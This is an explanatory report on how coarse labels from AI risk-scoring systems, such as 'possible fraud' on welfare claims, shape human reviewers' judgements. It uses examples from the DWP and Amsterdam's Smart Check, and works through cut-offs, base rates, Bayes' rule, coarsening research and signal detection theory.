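# How labels such as "high risk" and "possible fraud" affect people who review AI outputs

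## From a model's score to a label on the reviewer's screen

Public agencies, courts and banks use AI systems to sort large numbers of cases. The system estimates, for example, how likely it is that a benefit claim contains fraud or that a defendant will miss a court date. A member of staff, the *reviewer*, then sees the output and makes or prepares the decision. Often the screen shows the reviewer only a short label, such as "high risk" or "possible fraud", without the estimate or the facts behind it. Reviewers can hold up a payment, open an investigation or keep someone in jail, so it matters how they interpret the label.

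### One claim, from data to screen

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs the country's main working-age benefits, follows a typical sequence. According to The Guardian's *How the DWP is using AI to check benefit claims for fraud* (2023), the department feeds data from past claims into a machine-learning algorithm, which searches for patterns associated with fraud or error. The resulting model scores new claims, and those with high scores go to a human for review while the department pauses payment. Staff pay claims they find correct and investigate further where they suspect fraud. The result of each review goes back into the algorithm.

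Suppose a woman applies for a benefit under a system of this kind. The model processes her details and outputs a *score* of 0.62. A score is the number a model assigns to a case, often an estimated probability. The agency has already decided to check any claim that scores above 0.56. This figure is the *cut-off*, the score at which a case moves from one label to the next. Her score is above it, so the interface shows "possible fraud" next to her name, and a caseworker sees those words on opening her file.

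The claimant in this example is invented, but the cut-off comes from Smart Check, a model that Amsterdam built to screen welfare applications, tried on live cases in 2023 and then abandoned. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the model computed a risk score from 15 features of an application, and applications scoring above 0.56 were labelled "investigation-worthy" and sent for further investigation. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) lists earlier benefit claims, total assets and the number of addresses on file among the features.

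According to *Researchworthiness*, Amsterdam's entry in the Dutch algorithm register, one enforcement employee checked whether the application deserved investigation, a colleague investigated it, and an official in another department made the decision. Nobody therefore lost a benefit through the label alone, but it still had consequences for the applicant. Investigators could demand bank statements, summon people to meetings and visit their homes, and payments could be late in the meantime. A city policy adviser told the Pulitzer Center reporters that more than half of the city's investigations of applications found no wrongdoing.

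### The same case in five forms

A *label* is a category, in words or colour, that the reviewer sees beside the score or in place of it. A *flag* is a label with two states, shown or not shown. The DWP uses a simple flag for messages claimants send through their online journal. Software searches each message for certain words and phrases and weights the matches to estimate how likely the message is to be urgent. If the estimate is above a chosen threshold, the software adds an "urgent" flag. According to DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages*, the flag carries a mark showing that the model applied it.

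Labels and flags both involve *coarsening*, which means replacing a fine-grained score with one of a few categories. The agency in the invented case could have coarsened its score of 0.62 in several ways, or not at all.

| Form of output | What the caseworker sees | What it is about |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.62 | How strongly the claim resembles past problem claims |
| Label | "High risk" | The band into which the score falls |
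| Flag | "Possible fraud" | A score above the cut-off, in words that name a suspicion |
| Recommendation | "Investigate" | What the caseworker should do |
| Explanation | Four addresses on file; an earlier claim; assets just under the limit | Which facts raised the score |

A *recommendation* names an action, such as "release" or "investigate", rather than describing the case. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, calls it the product of a "normative mapping from predictions to actions". An agency with few investigators might attach "pay, and check in six months" to the same prediction of 0.62.

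An *explanation* is information about why the model gave its output for this case. The list in the table gives the caseworker something to check. For example, the claimant may have moved four times in a year because she fled a violent partner. The list does not show that the claimant did anything wrong, since having four addresses is not an offence and the model only reflects that past claims with many addresses turned out badly more often.

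*Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* (Gerlings and Constantiou, 2022) describes a European bank's test of a model that scored each money-laundering alert from 1 to 100. In one set-up, investigators saw alerts marked low, medium or high. In another, the software closed the lowest-scoring alerts without an investigator. When investigators closed an alert, they wrote a comment describing the outcome, but an alert that the software closed had only its score on file, so an auditor had little information about why it was closed.

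An agency can also withhold the label from the reviewer. The DWP uses a machine-learning model to check requests for advances, which are early payments to people waiting for their first Universal Credit payment. The model outputs a probability of fraud and classes each request as high risk or not. The employee who handles a referral receives no risk rating and does not learn that a model made the referral, according to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a transparency record from December 2025. The department also mixes in requests from a control group, which it describes as a guard against human bias. An experienced employee may well guess that a referred request is more suspect than most, but the control cases make that guess less reliable.

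A reviewer who sees the score still needs to know whether to read it as a probability. *Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the event occurs. Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues give a medical example in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*. If a calibrated model gives 100 women a 30% risk of cancer, about 30 of them should have it. Similarly, if the claims model is calibrated, about 62 of every 100 claims that score 0.62 should be problem claims.

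Smart Check did not meet that standard. More than half of the past cases in its training data were tagged "investigation-worthy", whereas the city's caseworkers had flagged only around 7% of the people they dealt with. Lighthouse Reports considers the model's poor calibration unsurprising given that gap. A score of 0.62 from such a model still indicates more suspicion than 0.40, but it can't be read as a 62% probability, and showing the decimals would have made it look more exact than it was.

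### Where the cut-off lies

Before a caseworker sees the label "possible fraud", people have decided where to set the cut-off score and what to call the cases above it. The caseworker's screen doesn't show either decision.

It is tempting to think that the data settle the cut-off. Wynants and colleagues argue that they cannot, because any cut-off puts a price on mistakes. Let *C* be the harm of acting on a case that turns out to be fine, and *B* the benefit of acting on a case that is a real problem. If *p* is the probability of a problem, acting is worthwhile when *p* × *B* is larger than (1 − *p*) × *C*. For a calibrated model, and leaving aside the cost of the screening itself, the best cut-off is therefore

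*t* = *C* / (*C* + *B*).

In one worked example, a model estimates a patient's risk of ovarian cancer before surgery. The harm of a needless operation is set at 5 and the benefit of catching a cancer at 80, which gives a cut-off of 5/(5 + 80), or about 6%. A patient with a 10% risk would be labelled "high risk" under that cut-off, although she very probably does not have cancer. A cut-off chosen to minimise the total number of errors treats a missed cancer and a needless operation as equally bad, even though it looks neutral.

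The formula can also show what trade-off a given cut-off implies. If Smart Check had been calibrated, a cut-off of 0.56 would have implied that the harm of one needless investigation is about 1.3 times the benefit of one justified investigation. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that Amsterdam reasoned this way, but its choice of cut-off implied some such ratio whether or not anyone worked it out. The cut-off appears to have been too low in the pilot. The model flagged too many people, and too many of them were flagged wrongly. Lighthouse Reports judges that a higher cut-off would easily have fixed that particular problem.

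The *positive predictive value* is the share of flagged cases in which the flag is right. It generally rises as the cut-off rises, and it depends on the *base rate*, the share of all cases in which the predicted thing is true. A caseworker who sees only the flag does not have either figure.

Some organisations set the cut-off according to how many cases they can investigate. Rotterdam, which scored its welfare recipients between 2017 and 2021, ranked them by a score between 0 and 1 and referred the top 10 percent for investigation, as an earlier Lighthouse Reports investigation found. Under such a rule, no fixed level of risk triggers a referral. A recipient whose own circumstances have not changed can enter the top 10 percent because other people's scores fell, and the rule would still refer one recipient in ten even if almost all of them were honest.

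### Which words name the band

In the early 2010s, court officers in Kentucky scored each arrested person on a pretrial checklist. Totals of 0–5 became "low", 6–13 "moderate" and 14–24 "high". The officers told the judge the level over the phone, but not the points. A judge who heard "moderate" for one defendant and "low" for another knew which of them had more points but, as Albright notes, could not tell from the words what probability of misconduct either level implied.

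There is no shared vocabulary for risk labels. At a 2014 meeting of experts on risk assessment in Washington, the criminologist Faye Taxman complained that the field had no standard definitions of low, moderate or high risk, although people used the terms all the time; CSG Justice Center's *A Common Language For Risk Assessments* (2014) records the exchange. Hanson, Babchishin and colleagues (2017) observed that these words strongly influence decision makers and that people in different settings interpret them differently. They then wrote new risk categories for two tools that assess people convicted of sexual offences. Public Safety Canada's *Risk Communication for Offenders* advises giving each word an explicit numerical definition and making sure that the word fits the action it is supposed to prompt. That would help a reviewer to read the label, but where to put the cut-off would still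 be a judgement about the consequences of setting it higher or lower.

### A prediction, a finding or an action

"High risk" is a prediction. It means the claim belongs to a group in which problems are more common, so it can be a fair description even if this claimant turns out to be honest. "Fraud" is a finding that a particular person deceived the agency on purpose. Someone can establish that only by looking into the facts, which the model has not done. "Possible fraud" falls between a prediction and a finding. Strictly, it means very little, since fraud is possible in any claim, but it puts the name of an offence next to a person's name before anyone has examined the file.

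An accusing label may also misstate what the model predicts. The DWP system in The Guardian's graphic scores claims for fraud *or error*. A claimant who misread a question on the form can resemble the cases in the training data just as closely as one who lied. If the interface shows "possible fraud" for both, it leaves out the possibility of error. Amsterdam's model learned from past decisions about which applications deserved investigation, so its label, "investigation-worthy", matched its prediction. But that label is close to an instruction, because a caseworker who accepts it has more or less accepted that the next step is to investigate.

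An explicit recommendation such as "investigate" at least shows that somebody wants a particular action. It may also give reviewers a defense, since they can point to the official advice if they follow it and turn out to be wrong.

### What each kind of evidence can show

One effect that researchers look for in these displays is *over-reliance*, often called automation bias, in which a reviewer follows an AI output that they could have known was wrong. The Municipality of Amsterdam expected this and planned work instructions and training to keep staff from trusting the model too much. A label may also shift a reviewer's *decision criterion*, which is how much evidence they need before saying "yes". A caseworker with a lower criterion confirms more frauds but also accuses more honest people, without getting any better at telling them apart.

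Tests of the model alone cannot detect either effect. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* for studying the prediction, the human decision and the eventual outcome separately, because an accurate model can leave decisions unchanged or make them worse.

Researchers can use theory to predict what should happen if reviewers think in a certain way. For example, Albright reasons that if a recommendation only conveys a risk level, adding one should have no effect on judges who already know the level. An empirical study could refute that specific prediction, but the derivation is not evidence of how real judges think.

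In a vignette experiment, participants read a short description of an invented case, and the researcher varies only the label. If participants are randomly assigned to labels, a difference in their answers must come from the wording. But their decisions don't affect anyone's benefits, and because the claimant is invented, there is often no correct answer to compare theirs with. In experiments with a working model, participants can instead judge past cases whose outcomes the researchers know. The model is sometimes wrong, so the researchers can count how often participants follow it into an error. The setting is still artificial, because a volunteer with twenty cases and an hour to spare doesn't have a caseworker's backlog.

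Natural experiments use real decisions. Some rely on a rule that gives similar cases different labels. Kentucky, for example, labels a defendant with 13 points "moderate" and one with 14 "high". Others rely on a reform that changes the display for only some cases. Liu and colleagues point out that agencies often introduce predictive tools alongside other reforms, which makes the tool's effect hard to isolate. The Kentucky law that introduced bail recommendations ran to about 150 pages and also changed which offences led to arrest, so Albright had to exclude the affected cases before comparing the rest.

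Reports from workplaces show how reviewers understand a label during their ordinary work and which parts of it puzzle them. Gerlings and Constantiou drew on meetings, day-to-day observation and 23 interviews at a single bank. If an investigator says that a "high" mark influences her, that is good evidence that it does, but she cannot measure how much, and colleagues who feel no influence may be mistaken. Inquiries and court rulings draw on documents and testimony about systems that have already attracted complaints. They can trace in detail how a flag harmed a particular family, but they seldom show how many flags did no harm.

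## What a label leaves out, and when that helps

A "possible fraud" flag can be right much less often than its wording suggests. Calculating how often it is right takes three numbers: the share of all claims that are fraudulent (the base rate), the share of fraudulent claims that the model flags, and the share of honest claims that it flags.

### How often a fraud flag is right

Suppose an agency receives 10,000 claims, of which 1% are fraudulent. Its model flags 80% of the fraudulent claims and 5% of the honest ones.

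| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Honest | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

Of the 575 flagged claims, 80 are fraudulent, so the positive predictive value is about 14%. Roughly six out of seven flagged claimants are honest. The model wrongly flags only a small share of honest claims, but there are 99 honest claims for every fraudulent one.

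Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same answer:

P(fraud | flag) = (0.80 × 0.01) / (0.80 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) = 0.008 / 0.0575 ≈ 0.14.

The calculation is sometimes easier with odds. Before the flag appears, the odds of fraud are 1 to 99. A flag is 16 times as common among fraudulent claims as among honest ones (0.80/0.05), so it raises the odds to 16 to 99, which is again a probability of about 14%. The flag is real evidence, since it makes fraud about 14 times as likely as before, but a caseworker who reads it as "probably fraud" will be wrong most of the time.

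A common mistake is to confuse the 80% with the 14%. The 80% is the share of frauds that the model flags, but the caseworker needs the share of flags that are frauds. Psychologists use the term *base-rate neglect* for failing to account for how rare something is. The mistake is easy to make from the screen because the same flag can be right far more often in one group of claims than in another. If 10% of claims were fraudulent, the same model would flag 1,250 claims and be right about 800 of them, or 64%. If only 0.1% were fraudulent, fewer than 2% of its flags would be right. If an agency develops a model on claims its staff already found suspicious and then runs it on every claim, the flags could become much less accurate in this way with no change in the wording on the screen.

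The unflagged group contains 20 frauds in 9,425 claims, or about 1 in 470, compared with 1 in 100 among all claims. That is reassuring about any single claimant, but the group still contains a fifth of all the fraud. Staff who check only flagged claims will miss those 20 frauds.

### Cases on either side of the cut-off

The 14% is an average over all flagged claims, and some may be far more suspicious than others. For instance, 60 of the 575 could have scores averaging 0.80 and contain 48 of the frauds. The remaining 515 would then contain 32 frauds, or about 6%. A caseworker who could see the scores would start with the 60, but with only the flag, they have no reason to open one file before another.

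The loss of information is easiest to see near the cut-off. If a calibrated model estimates whether loan applicants will repay and the cut-off is 0.50, an applicant who scores 0.49 gets the label "below 50%" and one who scores 0.51 gets "above 50%", although their chances are almost the same. An applicant who scores 0.97 gets the same label as the one at 0.51, but about 49 out of 100 borrowers at 0.51 will fail to repay, compared with 3 out of 100 at 0.97.

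Adding a third band would make the cases within each band more alike, but it would also create a second boundary where nearly identical applicants receive different labels.

### Measuring the loss

Izumo (2025), in *Quantifying Information Loss under Coarse-Grained Partitions*, proposes a way to put a number on what categories discard. Let *P* be the actual distribution of scores. Now imagine knowing only how many cases fall into each category, and spread each category's cases evenly over all the scores that the category covers. Call this flattened distribution *Q*. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another:

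*D* = Σ *P*(*s*) × ln(*P*(*s*) / *Q*(*s*)),

where the sum runs over every score *s* that occurs.

In Izumo's example, ten pupils score 0, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 5, 5, 6 and 10 on a test marked out of 10. With a pass mark of 5, six fail and four pass. Spreading the six evenly over the scores 0 to 4 puts 12% of the class at each score, but 30% actually scored 3 and nobody scored 1. The loss for the whole class is 0.521. With everyone in one category, the loss is 0.564, so dividing the class at 5 preserves very little information about the scores. A pass mark of 7 reduces the loss to 0.381, the lowest for any single pass mark, because it separates the one pupil who scored 10 from everybody else.

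Izumo proves that the loss is zero only when all the scores within each category are equally common, which will rarely happen in practice. He also warns against choosing a cut-off just because it minimises the loss. If pupils need 6 points to follow the next part of the course, the pass mark should be 6, even though 7 preserves more of the distribution.

The measure also describes the whole set of cases better than it describes any one of them. If flagged claims were spread evenly over the scores from 0.51 to 0.97, the loss within that category would be zero, because the flattened distribution would match the real one. But a caseworker reviewing one claim still couldn't tell whether its score was 0.51 or 0.97.

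### Why a rational reviewer would want the score

A reviewer who has the score and knows the cut-off can work out the label. They could then ignore the score and act on the label alone, so having the score can't leave them worse off. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, prove that the full score is the best display if the reviewer combines all the evidence according to Bayes' rule and wants the same outcomes as the display's designer.

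The argument holds only if the reviewer wants the same outcomes as the agency and combines the evidence well. A reviewer whose bonus depends on the number of closed files doesn't want the same outcomes. Even a reviewer who does may combine the evidence badly, and Dreyfuss and Hoong base their case for labels on that possibility.

### How a coarser label can correct a biased reviewer

Their example is a loan officer who reads an application, privately estimates the chance of repayment, and then sees a model's score for that chance. Assume that the score is calibrated and that the model has already used everything in the application, so the officer's estimate adds nothing to it. Assume also that the bank gains as much from a repaid loan as it loses on a bad one. The officer should then approve every application that scores above 0.50.

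Suppose this officer instead averages the private estimate with the score. For one applicant the private estimate is 0.40 and the score is 0.55. The average is 0.475, so the officer refuses the loan. This is a mistake, because 55 out of 100 such applicants would repay.

When the officer's private estimate is 0.40, the officer approves only if the score is at least 0.60, while an ideal reviewer would approve from 0.50. Both refuse below 0.50 and approve above 0.60. Between 0.50 and 0.60, they make opposite decisions from the same information. Dreyfuss and Hoong call this range of scores a *disagreement region*.

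Coarsening groups the scores on which the two reviewers disagree with the higher scores on which they agree. The officer now sees only "above 50%". If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, those above 0.50 average 0.75. The officer combines 0.75 with the private estimate of 0.40, gets 0.575 and approves. The applicant at 0.55 receives the loan because the officer can't distinguish it from much stronger cases. When the label is "below 50%", the average score is 0.25, the combined estimate is 0.325, and the officer correctly refuses.

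The method can also help with over-reliance. A reviewer who gives the model too much weight may approve loans at scores slightly below the right cut-off. Merging those scores with much lower ones makes approval less attractive. In both cases the label is true, and the designer doesn't need to know which bias the reviewer has. Dreyfuss and Hoong assume only that a higher score never makes the reviewer less willing to approve, and that the reviewer treats a band as some average of the scores inside it.

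The correction makes marginal cases look stronger than they are. This helps the loan applicant at 0.55 but hurts a benefit claimant whose fraud score is barely above the cut-off, because the caseworker will see that claimant as just as suspicious as the average flagged case.

### Why one cut-off can serve many reviewers

Dreyfuss and Hoong show that a two-way label could always improve on the full score for an officer who departs from Bayes' rule, if designers knew each officer's private estimate and so could choose a separate cut-off for every case. In practice designers don't know the estimates and have to choose a single cut-off for all cases.

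In the loan example, raising the cut-off from 0.50 to 0.55 has two effects. It changes the label on every application in between, and because most of those applicants would repay, the new label steers officers towards the wrong decision. It also slightly changes which officers follow the label. At a cut-off of 0.50, an officer who averages the probability implied by the label with their own estimate will follow the label whenever that estimate is between 0.25 and 0.75. At 0.55, the range is about 0.23 to 0.73.

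Since the second effect is small, the best cut-off depends mainly on the first. It is approximately the score at which the decision would change if it were based on the model alone, which Dreyfuss and Hoong call the AI-only boundary. They state two conditions for this result. Moving the cut-off slightly must make little difference to who follows the label, and the cases in which officers follow it must be similar to cases in general. The second condition is plausible if officers override the label about as often from optimism as from pessimism.

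The boundary depends on the costs of mistakes. For a calibrated model, it is the same *C*/(*C* + *B*) as before. If a default costs the bank four times what a repaid loan earns, the boundary is a 0.80 probability of repayment, and a label that changes at 0.50 would encourage officers to approve loans that lose money on average.

Some officers would make worse decisions with the label than with the score. An officer whose private estimate is 0.20 refuses even an applicant who scores 0.97, because averaging 0.20 with the label's 0.75 gives 0.475, which is below the 0.50 cutoff. If the officer had seen the 0.97, the average would have been 0.585 and the applicant would have got the loan. Whether replacing the score with a label helps overall therefore depends on how often officers' private estimates are this extreme.

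Under the same assumptions, if private estimates are unrelated to the score and spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75, officers who see the score make the wrong choice in one case out of eight, while officers who see the label never do. If the estimates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, officers make the wrong choice in one case out of four with either display. Mistakes made with the label are then more serious than those made with the score, because they are as common in clear cases as in marginal ones.

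Dreyfuss and Hoong accept that whether a label helps more than it hurts has to be tested. In their experiment, loan specialists made better decisions with a label that had a 50% cutoff than with the score.

### When the reviewer knows something the model does not

The loan example assumed that the officer had nothing to add. Now suppose an officer who follows Bayes' rule exactly learns by phone that the applicant's employer is about to close. The model did not have this information. Such news is twice as common among people who later default as among people who repay.

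A score of 0.55 means the odds of repayment are 55 to 45, or about 1.22 to 1. The news halves them to 0.61 to 1, a probability of 38%, and the officer rightly refuses the loan. An officer who sees only "above 50%" has to start from the average score of 0.75, or odds of 3 to 1. Halving those gives 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60%, so the officer approves a loan that will probably go bad.

| What the officer sees | Chance of repayment before the news | After the news | Decision |
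|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 0.55 | 55% | 38% | Refuse |
| Score of 0.97 | 97% | 94% | Approve |
| "Above 50%" | 75% on average | 60% on average | Approve |

After such news, only applicants who score above about 0.67 are worth approving. With scores spread evenly, a third of the applicants labelled "above 50%" fall short of that. The officer reasons correctly but can't tell these applicants from the others, because the label leaves out their scores.

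Suppose a caseworker knows that a claimant flagged for possible fraud had four addresses because she was fleeing a violent partner. If her score was barely above the cut-off, that explanation might be enough to clear her. If the score was very high, other facts probably contributed and are worth checking. A caseworker who sees only the label "possible fraud" can't judge whether her explanation is enough.

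So it matters how much useful information reviewers have that the model lacks. In Dreyfuss and Hoong's experiment they had none, since the specialists' own estimates did not help to predict repayment once the score was known. This setting favours labels, but it also weakens the case for having a reviewer at all. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, point out that the model would do better deciding alone under those conditions. Dreyfuss and Hoong answer that lenders often have to keep a person in charge, for example because of legal liability.

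Agarwal and colleagues studied a setting in which people could add information the model lacked, because they could search the web and it could not. In July 2024, they asked 1,501 online participants to judge whether statements were true, showing them a calibrated probability from GPT-4o, then a leading model. When that probability was 0.50, no better than chance, participants were right about 62% of the time.

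The researchers plotted accuracy against the probability shown and got a roughly convex curve, one that sags in the middle. This shape favours showing the full score. Suppose half the cases score 0.60 and half score 0.90, and a designer replaces both numbers with their average, 0.75. On a convex curve, accuracy at 0.75 is no higher than the average of the accuracies at 0.60 and 0.90, so merging the scores can't raise overall accuracy and will usually lower it.

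These participants also gave the model too little weight. When it was confident, they would have done better to copy its answer. This bias alone is therefore not enough to make coarsening worthwhile.

Grouping the probabilities into bands was nevertheless expected to reduce accuracy only slightly. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that participants would get 73.5% of statements right with the full probability and 73.2% if they saw only the average for one of three bands. Without any help from the model, they would get 67.3% right, so three bands would keep about 95% of the benefit. The curve was close to three straight segments, and merging scores along a straight segment doesn't reduce expected accuracy. Participants would see a number for each band (0.24, 0.57 or 0.81), so the calculation doesn't cover verbal labels such as "likely false".

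The two teams disagree about an assumption behind that calculation. Agarwal and colleagues assume that an average score of 0.75 has the same effect on accuracy whatever mix of scores produced it. Dreyfuss and Hoong argue that this fails when the reviewer and the model rely on the same evidence, because a reviewer who has read the same file can partly guess whether the hidden score is 0.60 or 0.90. In the fact-checking task, people's unaided judgements correlated only weakly with the model's, so there was little overlap of this kind. That makes the assumption more credible there than in a benefits office where the caseworker and the model use the same form.

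Better models may also leave reviewers with less to add. In their 2026 revision, Agarwal and colleagues estimate the effect of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model. The best design would still send some statements to people, but the combination would barely outperform the model alone. That estimate is specific to fact-checking, and a caseworker who can phone a claimant can get information that a better model wouldn't automatically have.

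### When a calibrated probability is hard to use

Reviewers who see the score may still be unable to use it well. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) examine reviewers who follow a common-sense rule: if they would approve a case, they would also approve it if the score or their own confidence were higher. They prove that in some situations this rule can't produce the best decisions, even though the score is perfectly calibrated and the reviewer's own confidence is a useful guide.

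An invented set of 400 loan applications shows how this can happen. Each cell gives the number of applicants who repaid.

| | Score 0.40 | Score 0.60 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer doubtful | 45 of 150 (30%) | 97 of 150 (65%) | 142 of 300 (47%) |
| Officer confident | 35 of 50 (70%) | 23 of 50 (46%) | 58 of 100 (58%) |
| All | 80 of 200 (40%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 200 of 400 (50%) |

The score is calibrated, since 40% of applicants scored at 0.40 repaid, as did 60% of those scored at 0.60. The officer's confidence is also informative. But when the officer is confident, the best policy is to approve applicants at 0.40 and refuse those at 0.60, which an officer could not reasonably guess from the screen. The score is right on average across confident and doubtful officers but wrong for each group separately. A label that divided scores at 0.50 would have the same defect. Dreyfuss and Hoong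 exclude such patterns in their model by assuming that a higher score and a higher private estimate both make repayment more likely.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call a score *human-aligned* if the true probability falls only when the score or the reviewer's confidence falls. With such a score, some version of the common-sense rule gives the best decisions. If the score violates this condition only slightly, the rule's decisions are still close to the best.

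They looked for violations in existing data on four tasks: dating paintings, detecting sarcasm, recognising cities and guessing incomes. The data covered 471 American participants who had stated their confidence before and after seeing a model's. The higher the model's confidence, the further participants moved towards "yes", which fits the common-sense rule. People with the model's help outperformed the model alone only on the city task, where the researchers found a single violation. This agrees with the theory, but the four tasks differ in many other ways, and the researchers urge caution because they did not compare aligned and unaligned scores on the same task.

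They propose calibrating the score separately for each level of the reviewer's confidence. In the invented example, a confident officer would see 70% where the screen now shows 0.40, and 46% where it shows 0.60. The common-sense rule would then lead to the right decision in both cases. For this to work, the officer has to enter an opinion before the system displays a score, and the bank needs enough past cases with known outcomes at every combination of score and confidence.

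## Why a conclusion without reasons can create suspicion or credibility

A caseworker who sees only "possible fraud" has a conclusion but no reasons for it. This could change the caseworker's judgement in at least six ways. Several may apply at once, and some would have the same effect on decisions, so telling them apart requires carefully chosen evidence.

### The label as testimony

If a colleague who has read a file says it looks fraudulent, a caseworker will usually take the remark seriously without hearing the reasons, assuming the colleague has some. A label may work the same way, with the reviewer trusting the conclusion because they infer that something competent has already weighed the evidence.

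A label may lose influence when reviewers learn that its source is often wrong. *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) describes earlier research in which people searched mammograms (breast X-rays) for signs of cancer. They relied less on a computer's markings when the researchers had presented the system as more fallible. The research review in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reports that the effect of warnings on disputed news also depends on whether readers trust the source.

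People may even infer a verdict from a label that doesn't state one. An "AI-generated" label on an image describes only how the image was made, but *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) reports that such labels made people less likely to believe true claims that the images accompanied. Participants may have taken the label as a sign of misinformation.

However, a reviewer could react to a label without inferring anything about competence. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* describes a theory that a sign of machine involvement activates people's existing beliefs about machines, which they apply before they examine the content. The mammogram research also gives this some support, since the computer's markings kept drawing people's attention after researchers told them to ignore the markings. If labels work this way, telling caseworkers about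 a model's error rate will only partly correct their reactions.

### A shift in the decision criterion

A label may also lower the caseworker's decision criterion, which is how much evidence they need before they judge a claim fraudulent. Signal detection theory measures this criterion separately from the ability to tell fraudulent claims from honest ones. The theory applies to any judgement based on noisy evidence, such as whether a defendant is guilty, according to *Signal Detection Theory* in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science.

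Suppose each file gives the caseworker an impression of suspicion that can be placed on a scale. Fraudulent claims tend to look more suspicious than honest ones, but the two groups overlap. The caseworker says "fraud" whenever the impression exceeds a certain point, the decision criterion. Let *H* be the hit rate, the share of fraudulent claims that the caseworker calls fraud, and *F* the false-alarm rate, the share of honest claims that the caseworker calls fraud. Then

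*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so that *z*(0.50) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. The first measure, *d′*, is the number of standard deviations between the average fraudulent claim and the average honest one. The second, *c*, is the position of the criterion relative to the midpoint between those two averages. A negative *c* means the caseworker leans towards saying "fraud". Both formulas assume that impressions of fraudulent and honest claims follow bell curves of equal width.

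Now suppose researchers give caseworkers the same files with and without a flag.

| | Without a flag | With a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate, *H* | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| False-alarm rate, *F* | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| *z*(*H*) | 0.524 | 0.915 |
| *z*(*F*) | −0.524 | −0.126 |
| Ability, *d′* | 1.05 | 1.04 |
| Criterion, *c* | 0 | −0.39 |

With the flag, the caseworkers catch more fraud but also accuse more honest people, and their ability to tell fraudulent claims from honest ones is practically unchanged. In the earlier example, the model flagged 80 fraudulent claims and 495 honest ones. A shift of this size would lead caseworkers to confirm about 10 more of the frauds and wrongly accuse about 74 more honest claimants.

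Caseworkers aren't necessarily wrong to shift their criterion, because a flag is evidence. With these numbers, they say "fraud" even when the evidence in the file favours honesty by up to about 1.5 to 1 (*e* raised to the power 1.04 × 0.39). If their original criterion was right, the new one is right for a flag that multiplies the odds of fraud by 1.5. The flag in the earlier example multiplied the odds by 16, so caseworkers would have shifted too little if that flag were independent of what they could see in the file. If someone had attached the flag at random, any shift would be an error.

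Patterson and Kunar measured both *d′* and the criterion in four experiments with a total of 152 participants, none of them medical experts. Each participant judged 300 mammograms, 30 of which contained a cancer. The message "cancer present" or "cancer likely" appeared beside 110 of the images, but only 20 of those contained a cancer. The message was right 18% of the time, and images with it had twice the overall odds of containing a cancer. Participants were much more willing to report a cancer when they saw the message, but *d′* showed no overall difference between images with and without it. The difference in criterion was larger with "present" than with "likely". The wording also had a small effect on *d′*, which was somewhat higher in the experiments that used "present".

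Whether following a machine more readily improves decisions depends on whether the machine or the reviewer is more accurate. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies signal detection to the advice itself, so a hit means accepting correct advice and a false alarm means accepting wrong advice. For example, a model might be right 80% of the time and a reviewer working alone 70% of the time, with independent errors. If the reviewer's hit rate when the two disagree rises from 0.70 to 0.82 and the false-alarm rate from 0.30 to 0.45, the pair's accuracy rises from 82.6% to 83.4%. If the model's and reviewer's accuracies are swapped, the same shift lowers the pair's accuracy from 82.6% to 80.7%.

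It is also unclear whether a change in *c* reflects a change in what the reviewer perceives or in how much evidence they require. Witt, Taylor and colleagues argue in *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases* that a change in *c* with a stable *d′* does not rule out a change in perception, contrary to the common view. If a flag made every file look more suspicious by the same amount, the hit and false-alarm rates would rise exactly as they would if the caseworker accepted weaker evidence. In simple visual tasks, at least, a shift in the criterion seems enough to explain the effect of a cue. In *Stimulus expectation alters decision criterion but not sensory signal*, people judged the average tilt of 30 striped patches, with a cue before or after the display. A model that moved only the criterion reproduced the effects of both cues, with a larger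 shift for the later one, which came too late to change what people had seen.

### Searching for what the label names

A label also gives the reviewer something to look for. A reviewer who reads "possible fraud" before opening a file may go straight to the bank statements and interpret four addresses as an attempt to avoid detection. Without the label, the same reviewer might think the person had trouble finding housing.

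If this account is right, reviewers who see the label first should interpret the facts differently from reviewers who record their own view before seeing it. Patterson and Kunar cite laboratory work in which people detected cancers best when they examined the mammogram alone before switching on the computer's markings. In their own experiments, people missed more cancers when every image carried a message, including "cancer absent" or "cancer not likely", than when messages appeared only as alerts. Patterson and Kunar had predicted this because they expected people to search more thoroughly when no message marked the image as clear.

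Neither result shows that people read ambiguous facts as confirmation of a label. Patterson and Kunar recorded answers and response times but not where people looked, and a mammogram contains nothing like a claimant's explanation for moving house. Experiments on face matching and lie detection are closer to the task of judging such an explanation.

A caseworker who interprets an ambiguous fact in light of a flag may count that fact twice, because the model may already have used it. Flags are supposed to guide the search, and it is reasonable to interpret an ambiguous fact in light of other evidence, but the caseworker needs to know whether the flag already reflects that fact. In the earlier example, a flag raised the chance of fraud to 14%. Suppose that having four addresses is twice as common among fraudulent claimants and contributed to the flag. If the caseworker then counts the addresses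 as new evidence, the odds double again and the chance appears to be 24%. An explanation could show that the model had already counted the addresses, but the words "possible fraud" don't.

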